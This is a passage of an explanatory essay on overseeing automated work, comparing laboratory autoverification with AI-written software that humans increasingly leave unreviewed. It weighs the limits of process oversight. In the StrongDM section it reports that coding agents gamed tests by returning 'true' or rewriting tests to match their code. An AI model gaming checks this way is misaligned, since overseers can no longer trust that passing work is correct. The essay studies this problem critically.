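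Laboratories also test the analyser itself by running control samples. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a system for thyroid tests. If the daily control results become unstable and staff can't correct the problem, the software stops releasing patients' results and sends them to people instead.

The HbA1c laboratory tried four versions of its rules on 47,887 samples, and they released between 78.8% and 83.7% of the samples without inspection. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* describes a laboratory that released about 79% of 83,699 samples for blood-clotting tests this way in the second half of 2017. Results from each of the four tests passed more than 90% of the time, but a sample was released only if it passed all four. These figures measure how much reviewing the software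 saves, not how many of the released results were correct.

A named person remains responsible even when others do the work. An American federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 493.1445 Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities*, makes a laboratory's director responsible for its overall operation, including whether staff report results promptly and accurately. The director may delegate duties in writing to qualified people, but ACHC's *Delegation of Laboratory Director Responsibilities* (2022) explains that she remains responsible for making sure those duties are done properly.

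*2021 CAP Accreditation Checklists Update* (Goodman and Sarewitz, 2021) describes further requirements from the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories. A laboratory must record its current autoverification rules in enough detail to cope if the system fails. A new director normally has three months to approve inherited technical procedures. When outside bodies send specimens to test the laboratory's accuracy, staff must handle them as part of the routine workload, so that the test measures ordinary work.

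The director therefore answers for results she hasn't seen, but she has approved the procedures behind them and has evidence that the equipment works. She also avoids relying on checkers who are less accurate than the machine, since nobody tries to estimate a patient's blood sugar by eye. A control sample shows whether the analyser is accurate, and the rules flag signs of error.

The clinic could copy much of this, but the rules would help it less because they catch implausible results, and a missed tumour produces a clear scan, which is an ordinary result. A wrong laboratory value can also pass every rule if it looks normal and is close to the patient's last one. The clinic could use old scans with known diagnoses as control samples, but these would show only how the software handles the diseases in the set.

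### Software teams that have outgrown review

Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer.

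The company reached the target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. Because there were also more pull requests, the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

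Code quality didn't visibly decline. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets. They recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer examine.

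Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, but fewer than 30% of those from users who run fleets of AI agents. The gap between AI changes overall and other changes was smaller, and it disappears after adjusting for who contributed them, so a few heavy users may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without an explicit review.

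In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes the three-person AI team he helped found at StrongDM, a security software company. The team forbids people to write or review code. Instead, people specify what the software should do and correct the system that builds it.

The team soon found that its agents cheated. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true", or by rewriting the test to match the code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user would do with the software, and often stored them away from the code. A language model judges how often the software would satisfy the user. The team also built working copies of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real services.

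*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) reports on a visit to the team in October 2025. Willison compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing department, but security software is the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed code. He also doubts that the approach makes economic sense, since McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month.

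A team that runs thousands of scenarios an hour can collect 3,000 clean results within a few hours, but the 3/*n* rule covers only situations like those in the scenarios, and only if the judge can recognise a failure. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the agents and the judge may share blind spots because they use the same class of technology. If they do, running more scenarios won't help. A laboratory's control sample doesn't have this weakness, because its value doesn't come from the analyser under test. McCarthy gives no figures for how often the finished software fails in use, so his account shows how such a team works but not whether its products are safe.

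### What process oversight can't provide

Even a manager who does all of this well can't say why the software misread a particular scan. Kozlovski discusses an example by Baum and colleagues in which Herbert, who runs a company's hiring, rejects an applicant named April because an accredited system recommended rejecting her. Herbert doesn't know that the system is biased against Black women. He can explain why he trusted the system but not why it rejected April, so he does little more than pass on its recommendation.

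Somebody who oversaw the hiring system properly could tell April more than Herbert can. A single rejection doesn't reveal a bias, but a comparison of thousands of decisions might show that the system rejects Black women twice as often as other applicants with the same qualifications. April would then know that the system was unfair, though not whether it would have hired her without the bias. The company would have to consider her application again to find out.

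Stanford Law School warns that when code nobody has read fails, people may not know why it failed or how to fix it, partly because they will have lost the skill to read code.

Until outcomes reveal it, a flaw that affects every copy of the software is also hard to protect against through process oversight. In the earlier example, the software always misses a type of tumour that appears on one scan in 1,000. A random sample of 3,000 scans would contain about three of these tumours. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors would probably notice only one, which would look like an ordinary mistake. If the tumours take a year to cause symptoms, a hundred clinics will have missed about 1,000 of them before the first outcomes are known.

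The clinics could limit the damage by introducing the software gradually. If only five clinics used it in the first year, it would miss 50 of these tumours instead of 1,000, and the five might discover the pattern by pooling their records. But the other 95 clinics would rely on doctors for another year. The doctors would make 47,500 errors on 950,000 scans, while the software would have made 28,500, including 950 of the rare tumours. Even if the doctors caught all of those tumours, the delay would be worth it only if missing one was more than 21 times as bad as an ordinary error. The clinics would also have to decide how quickly to introduce the software before anyone knew whether it had such a flaw.
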